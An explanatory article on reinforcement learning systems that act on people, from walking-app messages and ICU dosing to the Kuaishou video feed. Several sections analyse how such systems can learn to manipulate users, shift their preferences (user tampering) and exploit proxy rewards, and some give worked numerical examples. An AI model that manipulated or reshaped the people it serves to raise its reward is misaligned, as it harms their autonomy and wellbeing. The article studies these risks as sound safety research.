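# Reinforcement learning systems that influence people in healthcare, education and social media

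## Reinforcement learning systems that act on people

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its best-known successes were in games, where some programs learned to play Atari titles from the pixels on the screen and others beat leading professionals at poker. Developers have since applied the same methods to systems that act on people. For example, a fitness app tries different messages and records who then walks, and a video service tries different selections of clips and records who comes back. The designers choose a measurable result, and the software adjusts its behaviour to get more of it.

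When a reinforcement learning system is rewarded for something a person does, it may be able to earn reward by changing that person. Whether it can depends on what the system can observe and do, what counts as success, and the period over which success is measured.

### State, action, reward and policy

RL treats a task as a loop. At each step, the software receives a description of the situation (the state) and picks one of the available options (the action). It then receives a number (the reward), and the situation changes. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the software learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) explains that a policy may always give the same action in the same state, or it may give each action a probability.

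Textbooks call the software the "agent" and whatever it acts on the "environment". These terms sound odd when applied to people, but Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) use them this way in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*: "the recommender is the agent, and users are the environments".

"Total reward" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual one is the expected discounted return:

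**V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]**

Here s is the state from which the software starts, r₀ is the reward for the action it takes now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all possible random outcomes when the software follows its policy. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ once for each step it lies in the future. A reward fourteen steps away counts for about half its original value if γ is 0.95, and for less than a ten-thousandth if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts.

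The discount factor sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the software counts rewards when it chooses an action. Some designs instead add up rewards over a fixed number of steps.

### Four cases

The table below illustrates the vocabulary with four examples. The walking app is PEARL, which Lee, Hegde and colleagues tested at Google on users of Fitbit activity trackers (*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The intensive-care example follows research on programs that learn dosing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Zhao (2026) reviews this research in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. The feed is the one Cai and colleagues describe at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. The pupil's exercises represent a typical design, not a particular product.

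| | Walking messages | Drug doses in intensive care | A pupil's next exercise | Short-video feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | Age, survey answers, steps over the last seven days, day of the week, last week's messages | The hospital's record of the patient's condition and treatment so far | Past answers, errors and time taken | Age, gender, location, viewing history, details of the candidate videos |
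| **Action** | One of 12 options: six message themes, each in the morning or the afternoon | A dose of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | An exercise, a hint or a worked example | Weights that put the candidate videos in order; the top six go to the user |
| **Reward** | Change in steps over the next 24 hours, against the user's own earlier average | Usually survival, sometimes with earlier signs of recovery | Correct answers later on, or a gain in test score | A short gap before the user opens the app again, plus watch time and interactions |
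| **Who decides** | The software picks the message; the user decides whether to walk | A clinician, after seeing the advice | The software, often within limits that a teacher sets | The software picks the videos; the user decides whether to stay |
| **Who is affected** | The user | The patient, and the clinician who receives the advice | The pupil | The viewer, and people who make videos |

The four are at very different stages of use:

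- Walking messages: real users have received them, mostly in trials. PEARL ran for 60 days.
- Intensive-care doses: researchers have studied these mostly on past records, and Zhao describes the field as dominated by such retrospective work.
- Next exercise: software that adapts exercises to the pupil is common, but most of it relies on rules or on estimates of what the pupil knows. The RL versions come mainly from research.
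- Short-video feed: in routine use. Cai and colleagues report that their method has been "fully launched" in the Kuaishou app, and *PSG* (2026), a paper on another component of the same feed, puts the main app's audience at over 400 million people a day, who spend on average more than two hours each.

### Bandits and longer horizons

PEARL is a contextual bandit, a simple class of RL system. The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. The problem is like that of a gambler who faces a machine with several arms and wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins. "Contextual" means that the best arm may depend on the situation. A contextual bandit observes the current context, picks an action, receives the immediate reward and starts afresh. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper on RL, defines contextual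 bandits by the designer's assumption that the next context does not meaningfully depend on what the software just did.

For each user and each day, PEARL estimates the reward that each of the 12 options would bring over the next 24 hours and recommends the option with the highest estimate. Last week's messages form part of the state, so they influence the choice, but the estimates leave out any effects after those 24 hours. Lee and colleagues write of optimising "cumulative reward", but their formula adds up the separate days without crediting today's message for what the user does next week.

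A longer-horizon system does give that credit, so it can make a different choice. Suppose a feed can show a user one of two videos. If it shows her a startling clip, she watches for 60 seconds, then for 30 seconds on each later visit. If it shows her the opening episode of a series, she watches for 40 seconds, then for 50 on each later visit. A bandit picks the clip because 60 is more than 40. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is 330 seconds for the clip and 490 for the series, so the longer-horizon system picks the series. Both systems have the same data and reward, but only the longer-horizon system counts how the first choice affects the user's later behaviour.

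Kuaishou's system also uses a longer horizon. A user may request new videos many times in one visit, so discounting at every request would shrink the reward for future visits almost to nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore apply no discount within a visit and a factor of 0.95 from one visit to the next. They also tested the effect of the horizon using simulated users modelled on real logs. A simplified version of the system that counted only the next return brought users back after 2.001 days on average, compared with 1.961 days when γ was set to 0.9. The gain is small and depends on how well the simulation models real users, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

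### Predicting clicks and choosing actions

Many recommender systems (software that selects and orders the items a person sees) do not use RL. They use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict an outcome, such as whether a user will click on an item. The model is judged on how accurate its predictions are. A separate rule written by engineers then turns the predictions into a ranking, typically with the items the user is most likely to click at the top.

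RL treats a click as a quantity to maximise rather than a label to predict. For a single recommendation, this can make little difference, since ranking by predicted clicks and choosing the action with the highest expected clicks give the same list. The two approaches differ over a sequence of recommendations. A click predictor takes the user as given and forecasts her response, while a longer-horizon policy can choose an item with fewer expected clicks because of what tends to follow it.

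Real systems mix the two. On Kuaishou, separate models predict eight kinds of response to each candidate video, including watch time, likes, comments and follows. The RL policy sets a weight for each prediction rather than picking videos directly, and the system ranks the videos by the weighted sum. If the policy raises a user's weight on comments, she will see more videos that she is predicted to comment on.

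A feed can also have some of the properties of an RL system without containing an RL algorithm. If engineers retrain a click predictor every day on clicks that its own recommendations produced, the software is learning from the effects of its actions. Gilbert and colleagues argue that companies' use of such models can amount to "human-driven RL", in which engineers complete the feedback loop by adjusting the ranking when the metrics change. These similarities affect how widely findings about RL apply.

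### Learning from records and learning live

An RL system can learn offline or online. In offline learning, it works from a fixed set of records that an earlier policy produced, such as several years of doctors' decisions. In online learning, it acts, observes the result and updates its policy as it goes. François-Lavet and colleagues note that the core algorithms are much the same in both cases. An online system, however, also influences which experience it gets.

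The intensive-care programs learn offline from existing records, and researchers must then judge the new policy from the same kind of records, a technique known as off-policy evaluation. An early program for people with diabetes instead learned during use which walking messages worked for whom. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016) contrasts this with many treatments, for which a new policy must be learned from data gathered under an old one, without executing the new one. PEARL falls between these approaches because it chose messages every day but recomputed its model once a week, from the pooled data of everyone in the RL group. One user's response to a message could therefore change what another user received the following week.

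### Exploration as experiment

An RL system that learns while in use can settle on an action too early. Suppose evening messages happened to precede good walking days in the first week. If the software then sent only evening messages, it would gather no more evidence about morning ones and would keep following a pattern that arose by chance. RL systems therefore sometimes take an action because its effect is still uncertain. This is called exploration, while choosing the action that has worked best so far is called exploitation.

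PEARL used the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, in which the software picks an option at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise follows its best estimate. The size of the random share is unclear. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of a random pick and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, but they also say that a lower ε means more exploration, which contradicts the definition. The second statement and the usual practice of keeping the random share small together suggest that about 20 to 30 per cent of the messages were picked at random. Kuaishou's subtler method draws its eight weights from a bell curve centred on the values the policy favours, so the weights vary slightly from one request to the next. Training also adds a bonus to the reward for viewing histories that the system has rarely encountered.

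When a reinforcement learning (RL) system explores by acting on a person, it gives them a treatment partly to find out what the treatment does. Scientists define a randomised experiment as one that assigns treatments at random and then compares outcomes, and some health researchers explicitly run such experiments. In the first study of HeartSteps, a walking app, users were assigned purely at random at each decision point to get no suggestion (probability 0.4), a suggestion to walk (0.3) or a suggestion to break up sitting (0.3), according to the survey of earlier trials in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Google study. Researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial because it randomises the same person repeatedly. Exploration in an RL system is similar, except that the probabilities change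 as results come in and the experiment doesn't need an end date.

The rules for experimenting on people vary with the setting. An ethics board approved PEARL before it began, and every participant gave informed consent. Gilbert and colleagues point out that technology companies face no comparable standard when they optimise a feed, which implicitly involves experimenting on human subjects. Exploration is harder to justify in intensive care, where it would mean giving a patient an uncertain dose to learn from the outcome. Zhao says most healthcare RL works from records because unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

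### Advice and direct action

The intensive-care program also differs from the other three in that it provides decision support. It recommends a dose, and a clinician decides what the patient gets. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore the advice, so the patient's treatment results from what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. A study that scores only the software's policy therefore does not measure the treatment patients receive.

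Software acts on people, rather than advising them, when no person reviews its action before it takes effect. PEARL's walking messages meet this test, even though nobody has to obey them, because the action was sending the message and no one checked the choice before the phone displayed it. The user could dismiss the message or switch notifications off, but only after the system had acted. The feed also acts without review, many times in a visit. Zhao also mentions systems that control a medical device directly, and proposes requiring more evidence for actions that are more immediate and harder to reverse. By that measure, a machine that gives a dose without review needs far more evidence than one that sends a reminder to take the stairs.

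### Proxy rewards

In each of the four cases, the reward is a stand-in for what the designers want. The designers of a walking app want healthier users, but health changes over years and for many reasons, while the software needs a reward within a day. PEARL's reward is the user's step count in the 24 hours after the message, minus that user's usual count, divided by the usual count. If someone who normally walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500, the reward is 0.1. Other exercise, such as an hour of swimming, may not raise it. Lee and colleagues call this reward a proxy for physical activity, which is in turn a proxy for health.

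A proxy reward is a measurable signal that the system maximises in place of the benefit its designers want. In medicine, the outcome that matters most may be too rare to learn from easily. Zhao gives mortality as the example and notes that the convenient substitutes are imperfect, since using length of hospital stay as a reward can favour sending patients home too early.

In a video feed, the choice of proxy for user satisfaction can depend on the screen layout. *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper on a Kuaishou dataset, explains that where users tap a thumbnail to start a video, the click is the critical sign of interest. Where videos play automatically, there is no click to record, so viewing time becomes an important signal of satisfaction. Cai and colleagues instead used the time until the user returns, because they took returning as a sign of satisfaction. That signal arrives hours or days late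 and depends on much besides the videos, so they added watch time and interactions as quicker guides. The Kuaishou policy therefore learns partly from watch time as a proxy for return visits, which are themselves a proxy for satisfaction.

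## The argument that such systems will learn to change their users

A system whose reward depends on people's behaviour can earn reward by learning what suits each person, but it may earn more by changing people so that they respond more to what it does next.

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) gave an early version of this argument. It treated the choice of posts in a social network as an RL problem and argued that the algorithm could learn to manipulate users without the operator intending it. Its reasons were qualitative. Networks hold detailed records of each user and can measure the response to every post, and RL programs had already found strategies that people had not considered. For example, a program trained on an Atari boxing game learned to trap its opponent in a corner. Similarly, a social network's algorithm might learn to disrupt people's sleep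 because tired people buy energy drinks.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the argument to a wider public, first in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a video interview, he says that the way to maximise clicks is to show people material that changes each of them into "somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking". He goes further than Albanie and colleagues, claiming that the algorithms have already learned to do this, "at least according to the mathematical models", though he says that the data that would settle the matter are inaccessible.

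Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the mix of inputs a system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. In a feed, inflammatory posts may drive moderate users away, and repeated exposure to one kind of story may make the remaining users more interested in it. Either change can improve the system's score. A click predictor judged by its accuracy, for example, scores better when its users become easier to predict, even if the predictor itself has not improved.

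### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. The reward depends on what people do.
2. The system's actions change people's later preferences, beliefs or habits.
3. Some of those changes bring more reward later, within the period that the system counts.
4. Training can detect this gain and reinforce the actions that produce it.
5. The objective does not separate changes that people would endorse from changes that they would not.

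Anyone who accepts the first four premises should expect such a system to learn to change its users. This is a concern because, by the fifth premise, nothing in the training steers the system towards changes that are good for them.

The first premise holds for clicks, watch time and steps. It is weaker in intensive care, where survival depends mostly on the patient's illness and treatment, and the habits that could matter are the clinician's.

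### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows one of two items at each step and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users click item A with probability 0.4 and item B with probability 0.1. Each showing of B raises the probability of a click on A by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.7.

A is always the better choice for the next click. Over ten showings, however, the feed gets more clicks if it starts with B:

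| Policy | Expected clicks, 10 showings | Expected clicks, 4 showings |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 |
| B once, then A | 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6 | 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.6 |
| B twice, then A | 0.2 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.0 | 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.4 |
| B three times, then A | 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.2 | 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.0 |

Showing B first loses 0.3 of a click on average, because B has a 0.1 chance of being clicked and A has a 0.4 chance. It then adds 0.1 to the chance of a click each time the feed shows A. Three later showings of A make up the loss and a fourth produces a net gain, so starting with B increases total clicks only when there are more than four showings in all. Over ten showings, a fourth B would reduce the total to 4.6, because A's chance of being clicked would already be at its maximum.

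A discount factor, γ, has a similar effect. If the showings continue indefinitely, γ must be above 0.75 for starting with B to yield more discounted reward than always showing A. A contextual bandit, which counts only the immediate reward, never starts with B.

The system can find the better policy without any concept of persuasion, because it only has to learn that users click on A more often after B.

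### Causal influence diagrams

Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a real feed, but researchers can ask whether its design allows such a policy. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Agent Incentives*, based on causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for any other relevant variable, such as the user's opinion. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, but an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so an opinion that changes over time gets a new circle at each step.

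One of their examples is a system that recommends posts in order to get clicks. Its diagram contains this path:

**posts shown → user's opinion → clicks**

The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinion if influencing that opinion is a means of getting clicks. The formal test is a thought experiment. Take a policy that already gets as many clicks as possible and keep its posts the same, but give the user the opinion that a different choice of posts would have produced. The incentive exists if this changes the expected number of clicks, whichever of the best policies one starts from. In symbols:

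**E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]**

Here U is the total reward, X is the opinion, and X_d is the opinion that would have resulted from the alternative decision d. Both averages assume the best policy and the information the system has when it decides.

In the example with ten showings, the best policy shows B three times and then A seven times, for 5.2 expected clicks. Suppose the user sees the same ten items but has the opinion she would have had after seeing only A. She then clicks A with probability 0.4 rather than 0.7, and the total falls to 0.3 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.1, so the system has an incentive to change her opinion.

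The test ignores any reward the system loses by exerting the influence. With only three showings, the best policy is to show A every time. The system still has an incentive under the test, because A would get more clicks if the user somehow had the opinion that showing B produces. An instrumental control incentive can therefore exist even when acting on it would reduce reward.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram "admits" this incentive, meaning that some systems that fit the diagram have it, exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. No system has the incentive without such a chain, and a particular system may lack it even with one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams also cannot show whether one incentive is stronger than another.

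The definition leaves out side effects. If a feed keeps people up late but their tiredness has no effect on the reward, the feed has no incentive to tire them, even though they are tired the next day.

### When user tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to RL recommenders. It uses a thought experiment to explain why the diagram must include the user's opinions as well as her recorded clicks. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The system does not record how interested each student is in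 politics, though its recommendations may change that interest.

The path that worries Kasirzadeh and Evans is:

**recommendation → user's opinions → recorded clicks → later reward**

Designers intend the system to use a shorter path, from the recommendation to clicks to reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system uses the path through opinions, and they give two definitions of the term.

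User tampering is *learnable* if, at some step, the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions, meaning that it can influence them and that doing so would raise its expected reward. Tampering is therefore learnable in the worked example with ten showings but not with three. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe an instrumental control incentive as "present" wherever the path exists, which is a stronger claim than Everitt's theorem, where the word is "admits". Their definition of learnable tampering makes up for this by also requiring a gain in reward.

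A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it chooses a different action from the one it would have learned to choose if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system in the example does this when there are ten showings, because it starts with B but would have started with A without that effect. In a small simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard RL algorithm also learned to exploit user tampering.

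The comparison with an imaginary world excludes some harmful feeds. Suppose a feed learns to show angry political clips because they get clicks immediately. The same training would have taught it to show them even if they had no effect on anyone's views, so the feed does not exploit tampering under this definition, although its users' views may harden.

The definition also includes some behaviour that seems harmless. If people tire of cookery videos after watching many of them, even a system that is rewarded only for the next click will learn to switch to something else. This meets the definition because the system would not have learned to switch if people never tired of them. But the system is only responding to a change in people's tastes, and it gains nothing by causing that change.

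### Tampering with transitions

Earlier research on RL safety described reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that turns outcomes into reward. User tampering may seem to belong in the same category, because the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject this classification. In a feed, the reward function is a fixed rule, so if a click counts as 1 before the user's opinions change, it still counts as 1 afterwards. Only the probability that the user clicks changes. In RL, this probability belongs to the transition function, which gives the chance of each possible next state after an action. Because the user is part of the environment, Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as tampering with the environment's transitions.

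A walking app, for example, would be tampering with its reward function if it altered the formula to score 5,000 steps as 6,000. If it instead made the user anxious about missing her target, it would change how she responded to the next message without altering the formula.

The classification affects which remedies can work. Several proposals for preventing reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might alter has no effect on what the system observes next. This assumption does not hold for a recommender. The hidden quantity is the user's preferences, and her clicks are useful to the system because they reflect those preferences.

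### Feedback loops without an incentive

A system can change people without having learned to change them. Recommendations can shift preferences through a simple feedback loop in which a user clicks on something, the system shows her more of it, and her interest grows. A shift in users' interests is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned to cause it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied such loops mathematically and in simulation. In the simulation, the user's interest in an item moves slightly each time the system shows it, in one direction if she clicks and in the other if she does not. They call the process degenerate if her interests can move arbitrarily far from where they began. They compared five recommenders, including two bandit algorithms and one that always showed the items the user currently liked most.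 Interests drifted under all five, though most slowly under the one that recommended items at random.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed a different model with a similar result. They represent a user's preferences and each item as directions in space, p and q. Her liking for an item, p·q, runs from −1 to 1. After she sees an item, her preferences change as follows:

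**new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q**

The step size η sets how quickly her preferences move, and the symbol ∝ means the model rescales the result to length 1. Her preferences move towards the item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it.

If her liking for an item starts at 0.1 and η is also 0.1, then by their formula her liking rises to about 0.70 after 24 showings and above 0.99 after 50. A recommender could produce this change without planning ahead, by repeating any item she slightly likes. In this model, that crude policy also earns close to the highest possible long-run reward.

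Both papers assume that people come to like things more as they are exposed to them. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect. The papers show that feedback loops can change preferences under certain assumptions, but they do not measure how much real feeds change them.

An incentive can still affect the direction and speed of the change. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, interests drifted fastest under a recommender that selected the items whose appeal would grow most quickly. That policy also got the most clicks in the long run, so a system that learned to maximise long-run clicks would tend to learn it. Removing the incentive would remove that tendency but leave the ordinary feedback loop in place. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

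### Short horizons

A change in a user brings the system extra reward only if the reward arrives within its horizon. Many deployed systems have short horizons, which is a serious objection to the argument as a description of current products. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders had traditionally aimed to satisfy users' current desires. PEARL, the walking app, counts only the 24 hours after each message. It therefore receives no reward for making someone anxious about her steps next month, or for helping her form a lasting habit of walking, which its designers would welcome.

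The same paper by Carroll and colleagues reports that optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend, usually with RL. The Kuaishou system that Cai and colleagues describe is an example in routine use, with a discount factor of 0.95 from one visit to the next. If each showing in the worked example were a separate visit, that factor would be more than high enough to make starting with B worthwhile. Whether anything similar happens on Kuaishou also depends on how its videos affect its viewers.

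A short horizon may also fail to stop a system from acting on the incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and training. When a learner counts only immediate reward, any incentive to change users for later gain is normally hidden, but a second process that selects among learners can reveal it.

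Their example of such a process is population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to the settings of all of them. Each learner may count only its immediate reward. But if its earlier actions happened to make its users easier to please, it will score well at the end of the interval and be more likely to be copied. In simple tests, short-sighted learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive by themselves, but they often did once Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop.

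Engineers could create a similar outer loop by hand. Suppose a company runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most return visits. Each version may predict only the next click, but the company is selecting for effects that build up over the month. This is one way the human-driven RL that Gilbert and colleagues describe could extend a system's effective horizon.

### Slow changes and weak signals

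Even with a long horizon, training has to discover which actions lead to the later reward. RL does this by passing value estimates backwards, from later situations to the actions that led to them. In the worked example, the system occasionally shows B while exploring, and A gets more clicks afterwards. The system then raises its estimate for the situation that follows B, and later its estimate for showing B.

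Real changes in people are harder to trace to one action. A person's political views may shift over months while she sees thousands of posts, talks to friends and follows an election. The system's records can also be misleading. If the system shows B mainly to people who are already becoming interested in A, their clicks on A will rise after they see B, even if B has no effect.

Smaller effects on users take far more data to detect. Suppose an engineer randomly assigns users to see B or not and then shows everyone A once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the probability of a click from 0.40 to 0.50, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she needs about 385 users in each group. If B raises the probability only to 0.41, one-tenth of that effect, she needs about 38,000 in each group, roughly a hundred times as many.

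Proponents reply that large platforms have that much data. Russell estimates that social media has trillions of interactions a week. A system trained on everyone's records can learn an average effect that would be undetectable in any one person's history. This works best when many people respond in the same way within a fairly short time, and much less well when changes take years or differ from person to person. The premise is therefore more plausible for a growing taste for a genre than for a slow change in someone's values.

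A system may also not act on a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that it may be too hard to predict which recommendations would change users in ways that raise the score, or that other ways of raising it may be more rewarding. A feed can usually gain clicks by getting better at finding what people already like. While that remains easier than changing people, training is less likely to favour a policy that changes them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

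### Changes that people would endorse

The last premise is that the objective does not measure whether a change in the user is good or bad. Suppose item B in the worked example is a beginner's chess lesson and item A is a chess match. People who see the lessons come to enjoy the matches, and many would be glad of the change. Now suppose B is a clip that stirs up resentment towards some group and A is a partisan rant. If the click probabilities are the same, the best policy earns 5.2 clicks in both cases, and training reinforces it equally.

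Carroll and colleagues make the same point about standard engagement measures, which assign no value to a change in preferences itself. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as she stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues also give reasons, unrelated to whether the user is better off, why some preferences may produce more engagement than others. More content may be available to satisfy them, or they may be stronger.

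One objection is that changing people is often the purpose of a system. Teaching software should change what pupils know, and a walking app should change how much people walk. Krueger and colleagues accept that auto-induced shifts can be desirable, and give the example of a collision warning that helps drivers avoid crashes and so changes the data that the system predicts. But even when a system has a good purpose, its reward can fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. A walking app that counts steps gives the same score to someone who has come to enjoy walking and to someone who has become afraid of missing a target.

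Designers cannot solve this by forbidding all changes in preference. Russell observes that even reading the *Financial Times* changes what a person wants, and that nobody would want to stay the same for life. He also thinks it is not enough to ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change, because someone whose feed has made their views more extreme may believe the new views are right.

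## Influence, preference change and manipulation

Apps that encourage walking, social media feeds and teaching software change what people do, and some may change what people want. Anyone who objects to such a change has to explain how it differs from good advice or teaching. Researchers describe these effects with terms ranging from "influence" to "coercion", but they disagree about some of the boundaries.

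### Seven terms

Influence is the broadest term. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define it by comparison with a system that does nothing. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. A policy π influences her if

**P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)**

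where π_noop is a policy of never acting ("no operation"). In other words, the likely course of her state of mind is different with the system than without it. The method and direction of the change don't matter, so a news app that accurately reports an election result influences its readers.

The table illustrates all seven terms with an imaginary walking app. Its definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion follow *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), and its definition of a nudge follows Ashton and Franklin's *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022).

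| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | Any difference the system makes to what a person does, believes or wants | She walks more on days when she gets a message |
| **Persuasion** | An open appeal to her conscious reasoning | A message explains the health benefits of walking, and she decides to go |
| **Nudge** | A change in how options appear that alters behaviour without removing or forcing any option | Reminders stay on unless she switches them off |
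| **Induced preference shift** | A change in what she wants, caused by the system | After three months she would rather walk to work than drive |
| **Manipulation** | Hidden influence that undermines her decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness | The app times its messages for moments when she feels guilty, without telling her |
| **Deception** | Deliberately causing a belief that the deceiver takes to be false | The app tells her that all her friends walked further today, when none did |
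| **Coercion** | Restricting her acceptable alternatives | The app locks her phone until she has walked 5,000 steps |

Persuasion, nudging, manipulation, deception and coercion are methods of influence, and an induced preference shift is one possible result. Persuasion can produce a lasting shift, while manipulation can lead someone to make a single purchase without changing her tastes. Evidence that people's preferences have shifted is therefore not enough to establish which method was used.

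*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others with the truth. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can tell her about real, recent crashes. Coercion differs from manipulation because the victim's reasoning remains intact, and she rationally picks the only acceptable option left.

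Researchers disagree most about how persuasion relates to manipulation. The 2023 paper separates the two because a persuaded person generally knows that someone is trying to change her mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead counts manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, so a high "persuasion" score may or may not reflect manipulative methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this ambiguity by contrasting manipulation with "rational persuasion", which uses honest and rational arguments.

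### Four tests for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues wanted an account of manipulation that could apply to software whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They drew four elements from earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss problems with including or excluding each one, and don't combine them into a final definition.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if changing that person raises the reward it receives in training. Causal influence diagrams can help identify such incentives, but Carroll and colleagues warn that the objective is only part of the training set-up. A language model, for example, may learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. An incentive to influence people also does not guarantee that a system will act on it.

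A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test is meant to exclude accidents, such as a feed showing a misleading headline once while exploring. The headline may be harmful, its effect may be hidden from the user, and it may earn reward, but the feed does not consistently show such headlines.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is hard to measure, because users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert:

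- *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes covertness part of the definition and adds that the system's objective must be hidden from the user.
- *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails.
- Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works.

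Autoplay supports Ashton and Franklin's view. A viewer may know that a video service starts the next episode automatically to keep her watching, object to this, and still watch for another hour. Under the 2023 scheme, influence that a person knows about but doesn't agree to is coercion, but that seems the wrong word when she can close the app at any time.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Some apparent manipulation may be harmless by this definition. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly because changing the default takes effort. One could still argue that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

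### What intent means for a trained policy

Intent is a controversial term because it seems to credit software with a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a way that researchers can test through behaviour. A system intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the system, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

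In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a feed that shows item B three times and then item A seven times, which yields 5.2 expected clicks. Suppose the user's interest in A were certain to grow in the same way without B. Showing A every time would then yield 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 7 × 0.7 = 6.4 expected clicks, and showing B would gain nothing. The feed therefore showed B in order to change her interest.

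Researchers apply the definition without looking inside a system by changing the environment and observing whether the system adapts. Ward and colleagues show that this test is equivalent to their definition based on the system's beliefs if the system is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it still finds the best behaviour when circumstances change. Many trained policies will not meet this condition, and a policy that no longer learns may not adapt until engineers retrain it.

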